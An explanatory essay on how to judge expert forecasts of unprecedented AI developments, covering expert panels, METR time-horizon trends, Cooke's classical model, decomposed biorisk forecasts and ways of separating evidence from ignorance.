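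Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. As in the tournament, scores on short-run questions did not resolve the disagreement about the long run.

A forecaster who did well one year could still do badly the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421 and published new predictions on 14 January 2026. The following month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

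### A standing panel

Since June 2025 a larger panel of specialists has been answering new questions about AI in monthly surveys. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

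The experts and superforecasters mostly agree, but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. The computer scientists' forecasts do not differ systematically from the economists', which suggests that knowing how AI systems work does not give people a distinctive view of what comes next. Technical knowledge could still be useful, since the economists may have absorbed the relevant parts from public sources. Most of the panel expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

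In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant 5 problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The advance was smaller than the score suggests, but the experts were forecasting the score, and they had expected it to take five years to reach 33%.

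In one of the panel's broadest questions, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the question had asked about shares of panellists.

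But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that progress will be so dramatic that every panellist picks "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to pick it. She might answer 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average share. Someone certain that 60% of the panel will pick "rapid" would also answer 60%. After critics, including titotal, pointed this out, the organisers changed how they reported the result.

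Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. One organiser replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

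### A Millennium Prize Problem

The panel also answered a question about an unprecedented event whose outcome people could later check. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and 25 years later mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The panel's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve one of the others, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

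For 2030 the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. For 2040 the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains how he reached his own figures.

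Mayland began with the wording, under which AI would count as having substantially helped if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. A problem would count as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A yes by the end of 2027 would therefore have required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and Mayland gave that a 2% chance.

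He then looked for a base rate. One solution since 2000 suggests one every 25 years, but he rejected that figure because the problems were much older than the prize, with an average age of roughly a century. He did not turn this into a probability, but one can be calculated. Seven problems that have each been open for a century make 700 problem-years, with one solution. That implies a chance of about 4% that anyone would solve one of the remaining six within five years, and 12% within fifteen. Counting from 2000 instead gives 18% and 45%. As with the Edinburgh tram, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of past cases.

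Mayland was unsure how much to infer from AI's progress on mathematical benchmarks, because the prize problems require very long periods of deep thought. He also reminded himself that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines.

The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the start of 2025, Hassabis had said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a prize problem. Later press coverage suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype, which put him in the position of Goldman's novice. Hassabis had an interest in making his company sound impressive, but he also knew things about its work that outsiders did not.

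Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. He decided he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, and settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice the panel's median, and he suspected that the others had not seen Hassabis's remark or had given more weight to the prize rules.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that a fluid under a smooth outside force can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that OpenAI verified it in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof of another prize problem, the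 Riemann hypothesis, which people produced with Anthropic's Claude in November.

The century-long base rate was a poor guide to these results because it reflected how fast human mathematicians had worked on the problems, and AI changed how fast the work could be done. Yudkowsky had made the same argument to Hanson about Moore's law. Luck could explain a 4% event, but not how AI agents took only days over the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians for decades.

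Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, and apparently about the problem, although a rival company solved it first. Mayland gained by trusting a specialist with inside knowledge. But this is one prediction among many, and people remember the ones that come true, so it doesn't show that the heads of AI companies are reliable forecasters in general.

The people who worked on the system did not foresee its success either. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and set its newest model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the agents had their solution by 5 September. Brown and his colleagues knew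 the model as well as anyone did, but they had never seen a model this strong attempt a problem of this kind. Their surprise fits better than the tournament's AI results with the view that trust in experts ends where their experience ends.

### Why the forecast is still open

The problem has been solved, but the answer to the panel's question depends on whether the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Even if the institute counts 8 September 2026 as the date of publication, it cannot do so before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. Mayland's 2% will score very well, while a forecaster who foresaw OpenAI's proof but gave 90% because they ignored the institute's rules would score very badly.

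The outcome for 2030 is less certain. After the two-year wait, the institute will have a little over two years left to decide. It took seven years to decide on the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution into 2033. General acceptance may also be slow, even though the check in Lean leaves little doubt about the proof. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that the German mathematician Peter Scholze dismissed the news as "some kind of PR". Scholze thinks the point of the prize problems is to build human understanding, which a long machine-made proof is unlikely to do.

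Credit is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related problems, and Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. The dispute hardly affects the forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI.

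If the institute recognises a solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% will earn a Brier score of 0.36 and the panel's 20% a worse score of 0.64. If recognition comes a few months after that deadline, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.04, and the panel will appear to have been more accurate, even though the mathematics would be the same. What happened in September 2026 is therefore a better test of which forecasters understood AI's abilities, while the official score is useful for judging how well they read the rules.

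### The panel against the trend line

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and estimates how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person takes, at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the system usually finishes much faster than a person would.

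METR fits a curve to each system's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *k* describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which this chance equals 0.8. It is always shorter than *h*, but by how much depends on the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

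In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. This is a 50% horizon, which METR measured on a new set of harder tasks, so the eightfold difference from the panel's figure does not measure the panel's error.

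There is also no reliable way to convert a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. METR measured the same model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth as long. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about an eleventh of the 50% one. Applying those two ratios to 27 hours gives a range of 2.5 to 5.2 hours, which includes all of the panel's medians.

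The result for Mythos Preview is a fair comparison because it uses the same success rate and tasks as the panel's forecasts. METR published it on 8 May, when the survey was still open. It was 18 minutes short of the experts' median for the whole year, with more than seven months to go. Kinniment and colleagues later found that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The panel's medians were very probably too low, because progress would have had to nearly stop for them to be right.

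Extending the trend would have given a much higher forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach about 11 hours by the end of December. METR's previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days, which leads to about 7.6 hours. These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR says the trend at 80% is very similar.

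The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Extrapolating from the two doubling times gives a date between late November 2026 and early January 2027. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected less AI progress than the specialists, but they now expected this milestone sooner than the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's overall importance by more than the experts had. Both changes suggest that superforecasters respond quickly to new evidence, even if their initial forecasts are too low.

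### What the trend line leaves out

Individual points on METR's line are very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Equal steps along the line are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the line assumes that developers can achieve the next tenfold increase at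 their current pace, but the line itself gives no reason to believe they can.

People also disagree about how well the trend line reflects ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments by Naam, and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Extrapolations of METR's chart implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was likely because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But employees choose which tasks to give the models, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the figures will understate the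 progress.

METR's November update also covered work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on programming or mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they cannot do this for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research therefore has to judge whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, which METR's trend line cannot settle.

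## Ways to test and weigh an expert's forecast of something new

An expert's track record has the same limitation as METR's trend line. Goldman's other sources of evidence, such as credentials and signs of bias, do not measure how far an expert's skill extends to new situations either. Some risk analysts try to measure this by testing experts on questions similar to the one they care about. Others divide a forecast into parts they can check separately, or ask experts how much they don't know.

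### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts, which he called the classical model. Governments and research groups have used it to estimate nuclear risks, future sea levels and volcanic hazards, including those from the eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995.

The organisers of such a study want a number that nobody can measure yet, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They ask a panel of specialists for it, along with seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the specialists do not. For every question, each specialist gives a low, a middle and a high number. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low number, 50% for the middle one and 95% for the high one.

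The organisers then turn the answers into weights, using formulas that Cooke (2016) sets out in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*:

1. They calculate a calibration score. A specialist's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *pᵢ* stands for these probabilities and *sᵢ* for the share of the *N* true answers that fell in each interval, the mismatch is 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated specialist would show at least this much mismatch through bad luck, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.
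2. They calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower answers. For each question they choose a range wide enough to include the truth and everyone's answers. If *wᵢ* is the share of that range that each interval takes up, the score is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*wᵢ*), averaged over the questions.
3. They multiply the two scores to get the specialist's weight. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
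4. They average the specialists' probabilities on the question they care about, using these weights.

Suppose two volcanologists, Maria and Tom, answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every question has a range of 0 to 100 and each expert repeats the same three numbers for all ten.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high numbers | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
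| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 6.2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 62% | 38% |

Tom was overconfident, since four of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that he was 90% sure of. His calibration score still passes the cut-off of 0.05, and because his ranges are narrow, he gets 38% of the weight. If Maria's answers imply a 10% chance that ash will bury a nearby town and Tom's imply 1%, the combined forecast is 0.62 × 10% + 0.38 × 1%, or 6.6%. If two more true answers had fallen outside Tom's ranges, his calibration score would have been 0.0018. He would have received no weight, and the combined forecast would have been Maria's 10%.

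### How well the weights perform

Most specialists do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 specialists, only 133 of whom had a calibration score of at least 0.05. Most panels still included one or two people who reached that score.

To test whether those people were lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If specialists did not differ in skill, the real panels should have scored much like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles; chance alone would have produced two or three. The scores also seem to reflect knowledge of the subject. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical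 training institution in which teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions.

Organisers can seldom check whether the weights improved the forecast they wanted, because they ran the study to estimate something nobody could observe. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore tested the weights on the seed questions of 33 studies. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, so they tried all 45 and averaged the results. The weighted forecast beat a simple average of the specialists' forecasts in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in the later collection.

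The weighted forecasts did better because they were narrower. They were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions in the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for the simple averages. A city planning flood defences might reasonably prefer the simple average, because an unexpected flood could cost far more than an unnecessarily high wall.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both tests, and other researchers have found less of an advantage. Robert Clemen checked 14 studies and found that the weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and scored the forecast on the missing question. They found no significant difference across 40 studies.

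Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against the weights. Suppose one person gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The two deserve equal weight. But if the tester leaves out one of the tails, the person who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when the tester leaves out a head.

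A typical study has only about ten seed questions, which is very few for telling specialists apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The questions should also be independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because a single anomaly affects several answers. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament would have had this problem if used as seed questions.

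### The limits of seed questions

Seed questions must have known answers, so organisers take them from topics that somebody has already measured, which excludes unprecedented events. In their cross-validation, Colson and Cooke used some of a study's seed questions to predict performance on others from the same list. They showed that skill carries over between questions of the same kind, but did not test whether it carries over to unprecedented events. A volcanologist's weight is therefore good evidence of how well they will forecast the next eruption of a well-studied volcano, but much weaker evidence for a kind of eruption nobody has recorded.

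Beard and colleagues conclude that the method does not suit existential risks. They see no obvious way to find out how success at forecasting short-term AI milestones relates to success at long-range forecasting. Ten seed questions also cannot show whether someone can tell a 1 in 1,000 danger from a 1 in 100,000 one, for the same reason that ordinary scores barely distinguished forecasters F and G in the thought experiment about rare events.

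Organisers can narrow the gap by asking about something new, such as the result of an experiment that is still running. Researchers who study AI and biology have done this as part of a different method.

### Dividing a forecast into parts

Decomposition means dividing a forecast into smaller questions and finding the best source for each. Even an unprecedented event usually has some parts that people can measure, so listeners need to rely on an expert's judgement only for the rest.

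Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, used decomposition to study whether AI would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%. The participants also forecast when AI would reach certain abilities and what the risk would be if it did. One such ability was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The median specialist put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do this.

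A forecaster can check whether such answers are consistent by averaging over the two possibilities, as Ord and colleagues did for sound and unsound arguments. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the threshold cannot consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of reaching it in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%. A group's medians need not obey this rule exactly, but these fit the participants' views on timing, since most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

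The forecasters were wrong by more than five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. The researchers found the mistake quickly because they needed only a test to check this part of the forecast. If they had asked only for the overall risk, nobody could have seen that the 0.3% depended on an assumption that was already false.

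The true risk may not have risen to 1.5%, because the participants gave that figure when they thought the threshold was years away and may have pictured an AI that was also much better at other things. The figure also depends on whether a model that does well on written questions can help someone in a laboratory.

A nonprofit called Active Site ran a randomised trial of 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

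| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they underestimate the difficulty of tasks they do routinely. There were only 17 of them, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general. The trial was also small. Its percentages amount to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, so it could not rule out a modest benefit from AI. Newer models may help more.

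Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The first mistake would make an estimate of the risk too low and the second would make it too high, and nobody could have discovered either by arguing about the 0.3% estimate. After learning the trial's results, the median respondent lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

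The trial also gave Parry and colleagues something close to seed questions on a new subject. Before anyone saw the results, the 15 respondents who predicted them best had put the risk at 0.18%, somewhat below the median for the whole group. Forecasting this trial well is more relevant to the danger than forecasting an election well. But it shows skill only at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory, and there is still no count of past cases or safe experiment to show how likely that is to lead to an epidemic.

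The conditional forecasts can help a government even though nobody can check that last step. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the figure fell to 0.4%. A government that doubts both numbers can still see that the specialists expect these measures to remove most of the added risk.

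### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single percentage does not show how much evidence the forecaster has. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A researcher who answered 5% might have had good evidence that AI is safe or hardly any evidence. The AI models mostly agreed on about 10%, but they learn from much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

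Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking separately about the evidence for and against an outcome. For example, someone might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is sure to have a star, so the person's Belief (Lohn's technical term) in rolling a star is 1/6. Four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two is the person's ignorance about the three unseen sides. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

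An expert on AI can give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. The result of combining their forecasts depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is certainty that a catastrophe won't happen and how much is ignorance.

If they mean that they don't know, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. The part on which both are ignorant is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32 and its Plausibility is 1. If they mean that they are certain there will be no catastrophe, the calculation goes differently:

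- They agree on a catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03.
- They agree on no catastrophe to the extent of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68.
- The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them.

Yager's rule for combining evidence treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both become 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Two experts who say "15%" and "20%" may therefore support a combined Belief of 32% or of 3%, and a listener cannot know which without asking what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

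Lohn also shows how this could explain a large disagreement. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a more worried group at 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the worried group thought there was almost no evidence either way. In that case, the two groups would do better to discuss the evidence that AI is safe than the evidence that it is dangerous. Nobody asked the participants the extra questions, so this is only a possibility.

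These tools describe uncertainty but don't test whether an expert judges it well. Lohn acknowledges that experts may be no better at rating the strength of evidence than at giving probabilities, and that the rules for combining their answers can produce paradoxes. Both rules also assume that each expert's evidence is independent. AI specialists read many of the same papers, so the 32% probably counts some evidence twice. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends a different formula that gives a result closer to an average. A government would still have to decide how to respond to a possible catastrophe with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

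### Gaps in the methods for forecasting AGI

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of AGI for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so researchers can't use them to check anyone's calibration and have to use benchmarks instead. AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Few independent groups have tested the most influential forecasting models, which use trends in computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive.

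As with the extinction estimates, the wording of the question greatly changes the answer. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of the gap makes sense, because companies take time to adopt machines. But Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently can also move estimates by ten to fifteen years. They also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

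They recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do with a war they think unlikely. Governments would choose observable triggers in advance and review their plans when one occurs. Suggested triggers include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Using triggers does not require a correct forecast of the date. A government that had made the virology test a trigger would have reviewed its safeguards in 2025, even if all its advisers had expected that result in 2030.

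This approach still depends on choosing the right trigger. The virology test poorly predicted what novices could do with AI in a laboratory that year, so a government that relied on it alone might have overreacted. Sarma and colleagues advise watching several imperfect indicators together, and want organisations outside the AI companies to measure them.

### Questions for an expert

Someone who has to decide how far to trust a forecast of a first event can ask the expert:

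- Which questions like this one have you answered before, and who scored them? This is the idea behind seed questions. Correct forecasts of experiments that nobody had yet completed count for more than correct answers on familiar ground.
- How often has the truth fallen outside your 90% ranges? Cooke's calibration score measures this. The answer should be about one time in ten, and an expert who has never checked may well be like Tom.
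- Which parts of your forecast come from measurements or past cases, and which are your own judgement? Decomposition separates them, so that the listener can look for a test or a trial to replace some of the judgement.
- How strong is the evidence that it will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? These are Lohn's two extra questions, and whatever the answers leave over is ignorance.
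- What could you see in the next year that would make you change your mind? The expert's answer can serve as a trigger. If nothing could change the forecast, nobody will be able to correct it in time.
- How would your forecast change if we took a particular precaution? Williams and colleagues asked this about safeguards, and Sarma and colleagues want more forecasters to answer such questions because a bare probability does not help anyone choose between policies.
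- Who else has checked your model, and do they gain from the result? Sarma and colleagues found too little independent checking of AGI forecasts, and an outsider can ask about it without understanding the model.
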